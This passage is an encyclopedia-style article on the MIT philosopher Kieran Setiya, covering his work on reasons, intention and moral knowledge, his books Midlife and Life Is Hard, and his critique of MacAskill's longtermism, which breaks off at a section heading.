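# Kieran Setiya: moral philosopher and critic of longtermism

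## Education, academic posts and work on reasons and moral knowledge

Kieran Setiya is a moral philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on reasons for action, intention and moral knowledge, and also writes for general readers. In August 2022 he reviewed *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, in the magazine *Boston Review*. The book defends longtermism, the view that positively influencing the distant future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill is also a founder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to benefit others most. Setiya argued that the case for longtermism rests on a contestable claim about the value of creating new people. If he is right, the weak point in longtermism is a question about value that forecasts cannot settle.

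Setiya grew up in Hull, Yorkshire, and came to philosophy through the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft, whose letters led him to Nietzsche, Schopenhauer and Bertrand Russell, according to MIT News' 2015 profile *Good thinking*. He studied at Jesus College, Cambridge, and received his doctorate from Princeton in 2002. His first faculty post was at the University of Pittsburgh. He moved to MIT between 2012, when the author note in Schweitzer's listing of *Knowing Right From Wrong* had him as a professor at Pittsburgh, and 2015, when MIT News described him as a recent arrival. MIT's *Kieran Setiya* page now lists him as Peter de Florez Professor and head of the department. He has also written two books for general readers, *Midlife* (2017) and *Life Is Hard* (2022).

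### Reasons without Rationalism

Action theory is the branch of philosophy that asks what it is to do something, rather than have something happen to one, and what it is to do it for a reason. Someone who runs down the stairs to catch a bus acts for a reason, while someone who trips on them moves but does not act. In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), Setiya applies this technical field to a much older question, "Why be good?" Anyone who seriously asks this question assumes a gap between virtue and reasons to act, so that a person can accept that honesty and kindness are virtues and still wonder what reason there is to be honest or kind when it requires a sacrifice.

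Rationalism about practical reason is the view that standards for good reasons to act can be derived from the nature of agency, independently of ethical virtue. A rationalist first works out what agency demands of anyone who acts, then asks whether morality meets that standard. Rationalists disagree about the answer. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard hope to find a commitment to morality in agency itself, while philosophers in the tradition of Hume find only a demand to take the means to one's ends. Silverstein (2010) points out in *The Standards of Practical Reasoning* that both groups nonetheless consider the question a proper one.

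Setiya thinks it is a mistake to demand that virtue be justified by some further standard. On his alternative, which he calls the virtue theory, a way of deliberating is good as deliberation if and only if it is good as a trait of character. Whatever would move a virtuous person therefore counts as a reason. Setiya told MIT News that one commonsense response to the question of why one should do what a good person would do is "Isn't that how 'should' works?", and that his book defending the theory is in a way a vindication of that response.

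Setiya argues that we can't tell whether someone reasons well without asking whether their reasoning belongs to a good character. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday but wants to go to the beach with other friends instead. He knows the friend would forgive him, and he doesn't mind letting the friend down. For Setiya, the promise and the friend's need are still reasons to help, because they would move a loyal and considerate person. A man who gives them no weight deliberates badly, whatever he happens to want. By contrast, if agency requires only the efficient pursuit of one's own aims, he is unkind but makes no error of reasoning. Setiya applies the same test of character to a general policy of putting one's own interests first.

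Setiya does not list the virtues, which Silverstein counts among the book's few disappointments. Lillehammer, reviewing Setiya's later essay collection *Practical Knowledge*, observes that not everyone can think as the virtuous person does, since this takes the right capacities and a proper upbringing. Some people will then have reasons that no amount of argument can bring them to see, which falls short of what rationalists usually want from a theory of reasons.

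Setiya's argument for the virtue theory works by elimination, and it goes roughly like this:

1. We often judge a thing as a member of a kind. A good knife is good *as a knife*.
2. The standards for a kind can differ from the standards for a wider kind that includes it. Every parent is a person, but a good parent may be a bad person.
3. Where the standards differ, something in the distinctive nature of the narrower kind must explain the difference. In this example it is what being a parent involves.
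4. Dispositions of practical thought are traits of character.
5. So if good practical thought is anything other than good character at work in thought, something in the nature of practical thought or of action must explain why.
6. Nothing in the nature of practical thought or of action does explain it.
7. Therefore good practical thought is good character at work in thought.

Silverstein finds the claims about kinds "far from obvious" but does not contest them, because most rationalists already believe that practical reasoning is distinctive in some way. The argument depends mainly on the claim that agency is too thin to supply a standard of its own, to which Setiya devotes most of the book.

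His main target is the doctrine that people act "under the guise of the good", which says that anyone who acts for a reason must see something good in the action, or at least take something to count in its favour. If this were true, an action that was in no way good would fail by a standard built into acting, and rationalism would have a foundation. Setiya gives counterexamples in which people knowingly pursue what they think is worthless or even bad. A mild case would be someone who keeps scrolling through a phone at two in the morning and sees nothing to be said for it. Philosophers who accept the doctrine tend to describe such cases differently, so Setiya adds an argument that does not depend on counterexamples.

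Setiya's argument starts from an observation in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) that people who act intentionally ordinarily know what they are doing without having to watch themselves. Setiya uses a more modest principle, which he labels Belief: whenever someone acts intentionally, she is doing at least one thing intentionally, and not merely trying to do it, in the belief that she is doing it. He takes this to be a necessary truth, which therefore needs an explanation. The guise of the good does not provide one, because a woman can see a great deal of good in going for a walk without believing that she is walking.

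Suppose she goes for a walk because the weather is fine. On Setiya's account, she believes that she is walking for that reason, and this belief is also something like a desire, since it helps to cause the walking. Taking the fine weather as her reason consists in having this "desire-like belief". The belief is about the psychological explanation of what she is doing, not about whether the walk is worth taking. The account explains Belief, because it makes a belief about what she is doing part of acting for a reason. It also leaves so little in agency that there is very little from which anyone could derive a standard.

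Setiya then takes the rationalists in turn. Korsgaard holds that acting for a reason requires a practical identity, a description under which one finds one's life worth living, and this reintroduces the guise of the good. He attacks the theory of motivation on which the Humeans rely. The hardest case is J. David Velleman, who agrees that a person's belief about her reason is about what explains her action, not what justifies it, but adds that all agents have a drive to understand their own behaviour. That drive would give action an aim, and so a standard of success. Setiya replies that the drive is superfluous, because desire-like belief already accounts for our knowledge of our own actions.

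Silverstein's most serious objection is that Setiya's argument addresses action but not the deliberation that precedes it. The woman believes that she is *hereby* walking because the weather is fine, and she can believe this only once she is on her way. Rationalists are interested in the earlier stage, when she is deciding whether to go. Even if action does not require her to ask what is worth doing, deliberation may, and Setiya needs to rule this out because he argues by elimination. Some of his counterexamples may apply to deliberation too. A man can spend an evening working out how to humiliate a rival while thinking the whole project worthless. A rationalist would answer that even this man is looking for the *best* way to do it, and so is judging some options better than others. Silverstein also thinks that Setiya dismisses Velleman too quickly. Most beliefs do not move anyone to act,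 and calling this one "desire-like" does not explain why it does, whereas Velleman's drive would.

Setiya's argument by elimination is therefore incomplete. In a comment on Princeton University Press' page for *Reasons without Rationalism*, Jay Wallace states the result conditionally, which seems right. He says that if one accepts Setiya's minimal conception of practical thought, there is probably nothing for good practical thought to be other than what the virtue theory describes. Without the elimination, the virtue theory still has attractions and may be true, but it is no longer the only option left. Either way, it affects arguments about how much weight to give to strangers, including strangers who do not exist yet. If Setiya is right, nobody can show that we must weigh everyone's well-being impartially just by reflecting on what it is to be a rational agent; they would have to show that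 a good person would do so.

### Intention and practical knowledge

Setiya also develops his theory of intention independently of his dispute with rationalism, in *Practical Knowledge* (2016), a collection of twelve essays first published between 2004 and 2014. The theory's central claim is that intending to do something involves believing that one is doing it or is going to do it. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on intention, Setiya explains that this view is attractive because belief about what one is doing, and why, would connect three ways we speak of intention: doing something intentionally, intending to do it tomorrow, and doing one thing with the intention of doing another. It would also explain why it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not."

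Some cases are awkward for the view that intention involves belief. A patient recovering from paralysis tries, under anaesthetic, to clench a fist behind his back. He succeeds, seemingly intentionally, without being sure that his hand is moving. A forgetful man intends to post the bills on the way to work but does not believe that he will. Setiya replies that belief comes in degrees, and that forming an intention makes one more confident. The philosopher Paul Grice complained that such beliefs look like wishful thinking, because people form them without sufficient prior evidence. Setiya responds by appealing to know-how. A competent swimmer who strikes out for the shore does not have to infer from evidence that she is swimming. Her ability to swim entitles her to the belief and makes it no accident that the belief is true.

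In a 2007 review of *Reasons without Rationalism*, Majors doubted that the principle holds. Infants and chimpanzees have beliefs and desires that cause what they do, which seems enough for intentional action, yet they may have no beliefs about their own actions. Setiya can say that acting for a reason differs from the merely purposive behaviour of other animals, a contrast he draws in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, though it fits infants less well than chimpanzees. He can also reply, without weakening his own case, that if the principle is false, there is even less to agency than he thought, and the rationalist is worse off.

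### Knowing Right from Wrong

If reasons depend on what a virtuous person would care about, how does anyone find out what that is? Most people get their moral beliefs from their upbringing and would have different ones if they had been raised differently. Setiya told MIT News that it is easy to find this contingency disturbing but much harder to say exactly what is worrying about it. In *Knowing Right from Wrong* (2012), he separates three worries, about disagreement, reliability and luck.

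Kurth (2013), reviewing *Knowing Right from Wrong*, describes Setiya's response to a problem about moral disagreement. A stranger as clever and well informed as you might believe that one should be utterly selfish, and hold moral beliefs that all fit together. If coherence is what justifies moral beliefs, as many philosophers hold, the stranger's are as well justified as yours. You could then dismiss them only through "epistemic egoism", presuming without grounds that you are the more reliable judge. Setiya avoids this by arguing that the evidence for an ethical belief consists of ordinary non-ethical facts. An act is wrong because of its other features, such as causing pain for fun, and any act with those features must be wrong too. Evidence that an act causes pain for fun is therefore already evidence that it is wrong. Setiya calls justification in ethics "biased toward the truth" because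 the selfish stranger has this evidence and believes the opposite, so his belief is unjustified as well as false.

Machuca (2014), reviewing *Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that this begs the question, because the two parties disagree about which moral conclusion the facts support. Setiya never claimed that the evidence would persuade the stranger, and one can have good evidence without being able to convince an opponent. But the stranger can make the same argument. Setiya's answer secures the justification of whoever is right, but it gives neither of them a new way to find out who that is.

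The worry about reliability starts from the realist claim that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks about them. If nothing explains why our moral beliefs match such facts, the match would be a baffling coincidence, and it seems we ought to doubt that it exists. Setiya replies that we may accept a correlation we cannot explain if we have enough evidence for it, and that our true moral beliefs are such evidence. The philosopher Sharon Street compares this to concluding that you have won the lottery merely because you hold a ticket. Setiya grants that the reasoning would be no better than that if the moral beliefs had no support, but he thinks it is not circular because they rest on non-ethical evidence.

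A true and justified belief is not knowledge if it is true only by luck. Someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the correct time has a true belief about the time but does not know it. Setiya accepts that we would likewise lack moral knowledge if evolution had given us the moral beliefs that helped us survive and these happened to be true. There must be an explanation of why we use reliable methods, and he argues that only a constitutive tie between moral facts and moral beliefs can provide one. Constructivists provide this tie by making the facts depend on our judgments. Some realists provide it by making possession of a moral concept depend on a tendency to apply it correctly. Setiya objects that simple versions of both views make the tie too close, because they imply that a whole community could hardly be wrong about what is right, although whole communities plainly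 have been.

Setiya's own solution links ethical belief to truth through human nature. He suggests that human beings are by nature disposed to believe the truth in ethics when they know the relevant non-ethical facts. This is a generic claim, like "dogs have four legs", which remains true no matter how many dogs lose a leg. An entire society of slaveholders can therefore be wrong about slavery without refuting the claim, because bad conditions have kept its members from developing as human beings naturally do. On this view, people with true ethical beliefs are not merely lucky, because their beliefs come from a capacity that is part of human nature.

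Setiya does not claim to have shown that his optimistic account of human nature is true. The publisher's summary of *Knowing Right From Wrong* states the thesis as a conditional, "If there is objective ethical knowledge, human nature is its source", and Machuca notes that Setiya ends by expressing "hope" and "faith" that the condition holds. Kurth objects that the replies about disagreement and reliability both need principles that lead from non-ethical facts to ethical ones, and that those principles need their own justification. According to Kurth, Setiya's justification rests on the optimistic account of human nature, which leaves "just too much unexplained". Setiya suggests that our emotional capacities might connect moral concepts to what they are about, but he does not say how, or why anyone should trust emotions to that extent. This seems to me the more damaging of the two criticisms,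 because the replies to all three worries depend on a single hypothesis.

In a later paper, "Human nature, history, and the limits of critique" (2024), Setiya makes the hypothesis easier to believe. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Kieran Setiya* page, human nature in the relevant sense is the natural history of the species, which social and historical conditions help to determine, rather than a fixed essence. Setiya denies that this makes ethics relative to each society, but concedes that it limits how far a critic can stand outside a society and judge it.

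### Humanism

Setiya gives human nature a further role in *Humanism* (2019), a paper in the Winter 2018 issue of the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*. He asks whether it matters morally that someone is a fellow human being. Peter Singer argues in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that it does not matter in itself. Singer holds that like interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species, so a given amount of pain counts the same in a pig as in a child. He calls it speciesism to give the child's pain more weight just because the child is human, and he likens speciesism to racism.

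The usual defence of special concern for human beings is that they can reason, talk or plan their lives. But some people born with severe cognitive disabilities have these abilities to a lesser degree than some animals do. Anyone who bases human worth on such abilities must therefore rank those people lower or rank the animals higher. Setiya does neither, because in *Humanism* he bases special concern on being human, not on any ability that most humans have. On his view, the fact that someone is human gives us a reason for concern that we don't have for a pig or a dog, and gives that person rights against us that no other animal has. People with severe cognitive disabilities are human, so their worth is equal to anyone's. This view does not imply that a pig's pain doesn't matter.

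The difficulty is to explain why species should be relevant when race is not. On the virtue theory, good reasoning is good character at work, so the question becomes whether a good human being would care specially about other humans. A reasoner who belonged to no species would see nothing special in them, but that no longer settles the dispute. A follower of Singer can reply that partiality to one's own tribe has also come naturally to a great many people, and that Setiya needs a way to distinguish the two kinds of partiality.

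Setiya looks for part of the answer in our relations to particular people. In "Other People" (2023), he draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas to argue that human beings make distinctive claims on us because we can meet them face to face. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, personal acquaintance with individuals can justify a form of concern for them that a mere description cannot. Nobody now alive will be acquainted with the people of the year 3000, so if Setiya is right, any concern we owe them must be of another kind.

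## Books and essays for general readers

Setiya's writing for general readers grew out of *The Midlife Crisis* (2014), a paper in *Philosophers' Imprint* in which he argued that philosophy can solve the midlife crisis, "at least in one of its forms". He expanded the argument into *Midlife* (2017), a book that offers philosophy as self-help, and followed it with *Life Is Hard* (2022). Both books are mainly about how to live one's own life, but Setiya also takes positions in them on value, human history and whether one person can replace another, all of which matter for what we owe to future generations.

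### Midlife

People have talked about midlife crises only since the 1960s, and psychologists have discussed them more than philosophers have. Setiya is interested in the kind that can strike someone whose life is going well. He started from his own case, according to MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*. He was doing the work he had always wanted to do and still thought it worth doing, but he felt "a sense of hollowness in pursuit of projects" as he finished one paper, published it and started the next.

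His diagnosis develops a thought from Schopenhauer:

1. A project, such as writing a paper or making partner at a law firm, aims at an end state.
2. Until you reach that state, you do not have what you are after.
3. Once you reach it, the project is over and can no longer give your life direction.
4. So the satisfaction lies either in the future or in the past, and by succeeding you remove from your life something that gave it meaning.
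5. A new project only starts the sequence again. If your life gets its meaning mainly from projects, it can therefore feel empty even when every one of them succeeds.

Setiya compares this way of living to making friends "for the sake of saying goodbye". Kauppinen, in *Against Seizing the Day*, points out that Setiya's crisis differs from the usual crisis of meaning. Setiya thinks that a series of projects can fall short as a life even if each one is reasonable, but he does not suspect that his philosophical work is worthless or bound to fail.

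The remedy relies on a distinction from linguistics between telic activities, which aim at an end point that completes them, and atelic activities, which have no such end point. Walking home is telic because you finish when you arrive. Going for a walk or spending time with friends is atelic because you can stop, but there is nothing to finish. Someone who values an atelic activity has what she values while she is doing it, and doing it does not use it up.

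Setiya doesn't advise anyone to give up projects. Most of what people do can be described both as telic, meaning that it aims at an endpoint, and as an activity with no endpoint, so they can often change what they value without changing what they do. His example in *Midlife* is writing the book itself. That project ends when the book is finished, but while writing he is also thinking about philosophy, which has no endpoint. If he values only the finished book, he lacks what he values while he works and loses his purpose when he finishes. By also valuing the thinking, he has something he wants while he writes, and he can have it again after the book comes out.

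Kauppinen objects that the value of the process depends on the value of the project. If an accountant who does complex mathematics to swindle pensioners begins to doubt that her life has meaning, concentrating on the mathematics won't help her. And a philosopher can't think seriously about a problem while believing that it makes no difference whether anyone solves it. Schafer (2018), in *Living in the Present*, had raised a similar doubt about whether atelic activities can keep their significance if the projects they go with lose theirs.

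Setiya can accept Kauppinen's point about the accountant, since he never claimed that just any activity would do. He also denies that success is unimportant. In a 2022 Nautilus interview, *Life Is Hard. And That's Good*, he says that it matters whether a doctor's patient lives, but that the continuing work of trying to save lives also has value, even when a patient dies. The example partly supports Kauppinen, though, because trying to save lives would hardly be valuable if lives were not worth saving. The remedy therefore works only for people whose projects are already worthwhile, but these are the people whose crisis Setiya set out to explain.

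Kauppinen also denies that a completed project is gone. A degree in philosophy, for instance, lets you see and tackle problems you could not have understood before. This is a good reply to the third step of the diagnosis, at least for the young. Kauppinen concedes that such progress tends to slow in middle age, when a third or fourth book changes a career less than the first.

Elsewhere in *Midlife*, Setiya argues that we should not want a life without regret. Kelly (2018), in *Middle Age*, explains that for Setiya we feel we are missing out because so many things are worth wanting, and many of them can't be ranked on a common scale. Only someone who didn't see the value of most of them could avoid the feeling. Setiya also gives a reason not to wish the past undone. Another career might look better in the abstract, but that does not automatically give you a reason to prefer it, because you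 would be giving up particular people and things you love for something you know only in outline.

Setiya also hosts *Five Questions*, a podcast on which, as Penguin describes it, he asks philosophers five questions about themselves. Reletter listed 164 issues of his free newsletter, *Under the Net*, as of April 2026. According to his 2026 Boston Book Festival biography, he is working on a book about laughter as a guide to life.

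### Life Is Hard

*Life Is Hard* came out in the autumn of 2022, shortly after the *Boston Review* piece on MacAskill. Setiya told Prospect that he wrote it in the first half of the Covid-19 pandemic. It has chapters on infirmity, loneliness, grief, failure, injustice, absurdity and hope. In the introduction, which Princeton Alumni Weekly excerpted, he criticizes philosophers for usually starting with an ideal. Plato approached justice by imagining a perfect city, and Aristotle looked for the life you would choose if you could choose any life at all. Setiya thinks such a life is often out of reach and striving for it "only brings dismay". He starts instead with the hardships and asks how to live with them.

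Setiya refuses to explain hardship away. In the Book of Job, God lets Job's children die as a test of his faith and afterwards gives him seven new sons and three new daughters. Setiya calls it a "travesty" to think that the replacements could atone for the loss. The passage is about people who have died, so it does not show that creating new people has no value. But it is awkward for anyone who judges outcomes only by total happiness. If the new children are as happy as the first would have been, the total is no lower, yet Job has plainly suffered a loss that has not been made good.

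Setiya also separates living well from being happy. Someone alone in a simulation she believes is real may feel wonderful, but she is not doing most of what she thinks she is doing and has no contact with other people. A man who grieves for a friend is unhappy but may be living as he should, because he is responding to a real loss. Setiya admits to Nautilus that he cannot prove any of this to a person who cares only about himself, but he still thinks such a person is mistaken. He took the same view of the selfish stranger in *Knowing Right from Wrong*.

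Setiya's thoughts about pain lead him to reject a common way of adding up harms. He told Nautilus that no number of minor pains, each felt by a different person, would be as bad as one person's agony. A utilitarian would say that enough of them must outweigh it. Setiya accepts that one person might sensibly undergo agonising surgery to get rid of a moderate chronic pain, but he explains this by the way chronic pain spoils a person's memories and expectations. Strangers with one headache each have no such shared past or future. His view leaves open what to say when the harms to many people are grave, as they would be in a global catastrophe.

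### Injustice

In *Injustice is everywhere, so what are our moral duties?* (2022), a BBC Future essay on the theme of the injustice chapter, Setiya contrasts two answers to what an individual should do about the world's suffering. Effective altruists advise people to give a share of their income, often a tenth, to the charities that do the most good per dollar. Setiya grants that wealthy people should give more and that nobody should want to give wastefully, but he objects that effective altruism is a theory of philanthropy and leaves out justice.

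One of his examples is the "quality-adjusted life year", a unit that effective altruists use to compare charities. It gives less weight to a year lived with a disability, so saving a disabled person's life counts for less. This is a serious objection, but effective altruists could compare charities with a different unit. His point about complicity is harder for them to accommodate. Rich countries have caused much of the climate change that will hurt poorer ones, so their citizens are not just generous bystanders, and they let themselves "off the moral hook" when they treat help as a gift.

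For a better account, Setiya turns to the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who used "structural injustice" for injustice that arises from the combined actions of many people, even if none of them acts unjustly. American schools depend on local taxes, for example, so families who move to a rich town for its schools help sustain a system that leaves poor, disproportionately Black districts with less money. Young does not blame them for wanting a good education for their children. She holds that they share a responsibility to change the system, and that they can do so only by joining with others. Setiya chose Fossil Free MIT, a student group whose 2014 campaign led to the university's first climate plan.

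Setiya advises readers to pick one issue and find a local group. An effective altruist would ask which issue to pick, and he offers little help with that. He agrees that small effects count. A protest, he writes, "adds its fraction to the odds of change", and saving one life matters as much when two million are in danger as when two are. He and effective altruists disagree about whether our connection to a harm affects how much we must do about it. Young's model can cover future victims of climate change, because people alive now are helping to cause the harm those victims will suffer. It is much harder to apply to people who will never exist if humanity dies out, since they will not be there to suffer an injustice.

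### Absurdity and the end of history

Setiya had already defended the question "What is the meaning of life?" in an *Aeon* essay republished in Erraticus as *Meaning of Life No Longer Matters to Philosophers* (2018). He distinguished it from the question of what makes an individual's life meaningful. The meaning of life, if there is one, would be a truth about us and the world that ought to reconcile us to suffering and injustice. At the time, he said that life "might" have such a meaning.

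In *Life Is Hard*, Setiya argues that how we should feel about human life as a whole depends on what human beings do. We have seen only part of it so far, he explained to Nautilus. If history turns out to be a slow movement towards justice and human flourishing, we may be able to affirm it, but that will take hundreds or thousands of years to settle. New Humanist compares this to the grand narratives of Hegel and Marx, except that Setiya thinks nothing guarantees the outcome.

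In her Los Angeles Review of Books review of *Life Is Hard*, the philosopher Helena de Bres is surprised that Setiya tells individuals not to define their lives by a single goal, yet makes the meaning of human life depend on whether humanity can "limp slowly, painfully, contingently toward a justice that repairs" the past. She would rather look for meaning in the lives of artists, teachers and parents. Setiya could reply that she is answering a question about individual lives, which he keeps separate from the meaning of human life as a whole. But she is right to ask why that meaning should depend on justice in particular, when so much else in human history is worth affirming.

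Setiya also values things other than justice. In *Midlife* he recommended activities with "existential value", which make life worth living in the first place, from philosophy to telling funny stories. In a review of *Life Is Hard*, Cummins notes Setiya's fear of "cultural devastation", the loss of art, science and ordinary human pleasures. Setiya told Nautilus that the fight against injustice must have a point beyond itself, namely that there should be lives positively worth living. This suggests a broader view than the one de Bres attacks, though it doesn't explain why justice has a special role.

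On either version, human extinction would matter for a reason that does not depend on how many happy people might have lived. If humanity died out this century, its history would end with its worst wrongs unrepaired, and we could no longer hope that it would become something we can affirm. But it does not follow that human history should last as long or include as many people as possible. If humanity achieved justice and died out after some thousands of years, its history could apparently have all the meaning Setiya hopes for. He returned to the idea of continuing the human story in a talk in December 2022.

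### Hope

Setiya is ambivalent about hope, which can turn into wishful thinking or an excuse to do nothing. In a note on the book, published by Zeringue (2022), he borrows from Thomas Aquinas a distinction between hope as a passion and the virtue of hoping well. To hope well, one must be "realistic about probabilities", and the useful question is what to hope for. In an interview with Thought Economics, he applies this to global warming, saying that if a limit of 1.5 degrees is no longer realistic, we should hope for 1.6, and failing that 1.7, and then do something about it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Beyond ‘positive thinking’*, he says it can be a consolation to care about humanity in 2100 or 2150, because the next fifty years will be hard even if things go well.

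### Future people before the 2022 review

Setiya has been concerned with the long-term future since at least 2015, when he told MIT News that he would devote much of an introductory ethics course to climate change. He said that decisions in the next generation would affect "many billions of humans", and possibly "whether human life will exist in a few hundred years' time". He hoped to teach this in a way that was "not just demoralizing". Around 2018 he and a colleague developed a class on the ethics of climate change.

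The two worries he mentioned in 2015 differ because someone can object to leaving billions of people a damaged planet without having any view about whether there should be billions of people. Explaining why extinction would be bad requires saying something about the value of there being people at all.

While working on his book about adversity, Setiya wrote about the creation of people in "Creation: Pro(-) and Con", a 2021 essay in *The Hedgehog Review*. The magazine's summary is that parents give their children "the gift of life" but also impose "these terrible costs" on them. Setiya had thus taught and written about future generations, extinction and procreation before he reviewed MacAskill.

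A longtermist can accept that life includes terrible harms, subtract them from the benefits, and count only the lives in which the benefits are greater. Setiya challenged MacAskill on the further question of whether adding such a life makes the world better.

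## The 2022 review of What We Owe the Future

Setiya published *The New Moral Mathematics* in *Boston Review* on 15 August 2022. Much of MacAskill's book deals with practical questions, such as how a civilisation might collapse and whether it could recover, but Setiya is more interested in whether future people matter in the way MacAskill thinks they do. He argues that MacAskill's answer rests on "contentious, counterintuitive claims" in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

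### MacAskill's premises

MacAskill sums up the case for longtermism in three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. Setiya agrees that the premises are simple and thinks most people concerned about climate change would accept them. They are hard to deny. If a company buries drums of poison that will leak in two hundred years, the people who drink the water will be as ill as anyone poisoned today, and the fact that nobody can name them yet is no excuse. Hyde (2023), an otherwise scathing review of the book, quotes MacAskill's claim that "distance in time is like distance in space".

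The third premise may look weaker because we know so little about the far future. City Journal's mostly sympathetic review replies that we can still make broad predictions, such as that an asteroid impact would make extinction more likely. Ignorance is also a problem for nearly every moral and political project, not just MacAskill's.

But none of the three premises implies that it would be good for there to be more people. The poison is bad for whoever is there to drink it, however many or few they are. MacAskill nevertheless concludes that we should try to ensure that "future civilization will be big". City Journal explains his aim with a graph of the quality of human life over time. We can raise the line or make it longer, and MacAskill wants the largest possible area under it. Cleaning up the poison raises the line, whereas preventing extinction mainly makes it longer. A longer line is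 better in itself only if the extra lives make the world better just by being lived. MacAskill argues in his book that they do, if the people living them are happy enough, and Setiya criticizes this claim.

### Eight million expected lives

Setiya illustrates how much the claim matters with a sum. A typical mammalian species lasts about a million years. If humanity survives for another million years at a tenth of its present population, there will be 8 trillion more people. (With lifespans of about a hundred years, 800 million people would replace themselves 10,000 times.) Suppose you can either save a million people today or reduce the probability of premature extinction by 0.0001 percent, which is one in a million. The expected number of lives saved is the number at stake multiplied by the probability of saving them:

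0.000001 × 8,000,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

Eight million is more than one million, so someone who maximises expected well-being should reduce the risk and let the million die.

The result depends on the assumption that humanity will last a million years if it escapes this one danger. If there were also a 1 percent chance of extinction in every later century, humanity could expect to last only about 10,000 years. About 80 billion lives would then be at stake, and the same reduction in risk would save 80,000 of them in expectation, which is fewer than a million.

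Setiya's objection would apply even if we were sure of the million years, because he doubts that the 8 trillion lives belong in the sum. Without them, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction today would save about 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. That is well worth doing, but not if it means letting a million people die.

### Why it matters to people who reject utilitarianism

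Utilitarians hold that we must always maximise total expected well-being. Setiya points out that this rules out giving extra weight to one's own interests or those of loved ones. It also permits terrible means. If killing a million people would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million, with no other bad effects, a utilitarian should kill them.

Setiya does not dismiss longtermism along with utilitarianism. Even if we may put our families first and must not violate anyone's rights, we should still care about strangers, some of whom may not exist yet. He writes that the "moral mathematics" of adding up well-being may not be the whole of ethics, but it seems a vital part of altruism or charity. A donor who gives away a tenth of her income, as Giving What We Can encourages people to do, still has to choose where the money goes. She violates no one's rights by funding research on pandemics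 instead of malaria nets. If the 8 trillion lives belong in the sum, she has a powerful reason to choose whichever does more to prevent extinction.

Setiya is careful to describe effective altruism as a "bounded altruism" that respects the rights of others. He therefore can't refute MacAskill just by listing the horrors of utilitarianism, and has to show that the sum is flawed even as a guide to charity.

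### Peace, catastrophe and extinction

*Neutrality about creating good lives* (Steele, 2022) quotes Setiya's comparison of three outcomes: world peace, the death of 99 percent of the world's population, and human extinction. The comparison comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Nearly everyone agrees that peace is the best outcome and extinction the worst. According to Setiya, many people would see a greater gap between peace and the death of 99 percent than between the death of 99 percent and extinction. Longtermists see the second gap as greater, because they expect that humanity could recover from the loss of 99 percent, while extinction would prevent the existence of "trillions upon trillions" of people.

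With 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of them causes 7.92 billion deaths, and extinction causes another 80 million. If we count only these deaths, the difference between peace and the catastrophe is 99 times as great as the difference between the catastrophe and extinction. If we also count the 8 trillion future lives lost to extinction, the second difference is about a thousand times as great as the first.

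City Journal describes the longtermist as thinking that extinction "in some sense, kills billions more who might someday live". But failing to bring a person into existence doesn't kill her. We might still regret that she will never live, but that regret needs a separate argument, not just a comparison with killing. Many people's intuitions favour Setiya here, though some of these people may have forgotten about future generations. Others may want humanity to continue for reasons unrelated to the number of happy lives, as Setiya does in *Life Is Hard*.

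### The total view and neutrality

On the total view, one population is better than another if it contains more total well-being. Anyone who accepts this view has to count the 8 trillion lives. The view also leads to what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. For example, 10 billion people who each have a well-being of 80 have a total of 800 billion. A trillion people who each have a well-being of 1 have a total of 1 trillion, so theirs would be the better world.

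In *Puzzles for Everyone*, Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to utilitarianism, writes that Setiya rejects the total view because of this implication. But rejecting it doesn't refute MacAskill, whose longtermism is weaker than total utilitarianism, as Chappell points out. One could think that excellent lives improve the world but barely tolerable ones do not.

Setiya defends neutrality, the view that adding a person with a good enough life does not in itself make the world better or worse. The person's effects on others, such as bringing joy to her parents or curing a disease, still count as usual. The view covers only good enough lives because most people who find neutrality attractive still think it bad to create someone whose life will be miserable. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed a similar thought in 1973. He held that we should want the people who exist to be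 happy, but need not care whether more happy people come to exist.

### MacAskill's case against neutrality

Hyde lists MacAskill's arguments against neutrality, beginning with the exception for miserable lives. MacAskill argues that whatever makes it bad to create an unhappy person should also make it good to create a happy one. Defenders of neutrality need to explain the difference, and Steele mentions an explanation from Johann Frick and Jacob Nebel, who hold that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existing. If a miserable child is born, we have reason to regret that child's life, but nobody misses out if a happy child is never born.

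MacAskill also appeals to his nephews and nieces, whose existence seems to him to have made the world better. Setiya replies, as quoted in City Journal, that once someone is born, "you should welcome their existence as a good thing". He denies that this commits you to thinking, before the birth, that the world would be better with them in it. City Journal asks how adding something good, with nothing bad alongside it, could fail to be an improvement. Setiya could draw on *Midlife*, where he argued that attachment to particular people gives us reasons we would not have if we knew them only in outline. An uncle has such reasons to be glad that his niece exists, but nobody had them before she was born. This explains why his gladness is appropriate, but not why an impartial observer, who is attached to no one, should deny that the world is better with her in it.

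MacAskill cites a 2022 study in the journal *Cognition*, in which psychologists found that people generally think it is good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. Hyde objects that this doesn't show what people *should* think. That is true, but neutrality owes much of its appeal to seeming like common sense. If most people don't share the intuition, its defenders need to rely more on arguments.

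MacAskill also argues from the fragility of identity. A slight change in the time of conception would have produced a different person, so any large policy will eventually change who is born. If we prevent dangerous warming, the people of 2200 will be better off than the people who would otherwise have lived then, but they will be different people. We still think we would have improved the future, and MacAskill infers that creating happier people must be good. Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, replies that we can have obligations to "those that come after us", whoever they turn out to be. The reply works if the populations we compare are the same size. We can think it better for the people of 2200 to be happy than for different people to be unhappy, without thinking that there should be more of them.

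### Is neutrality incoherent?

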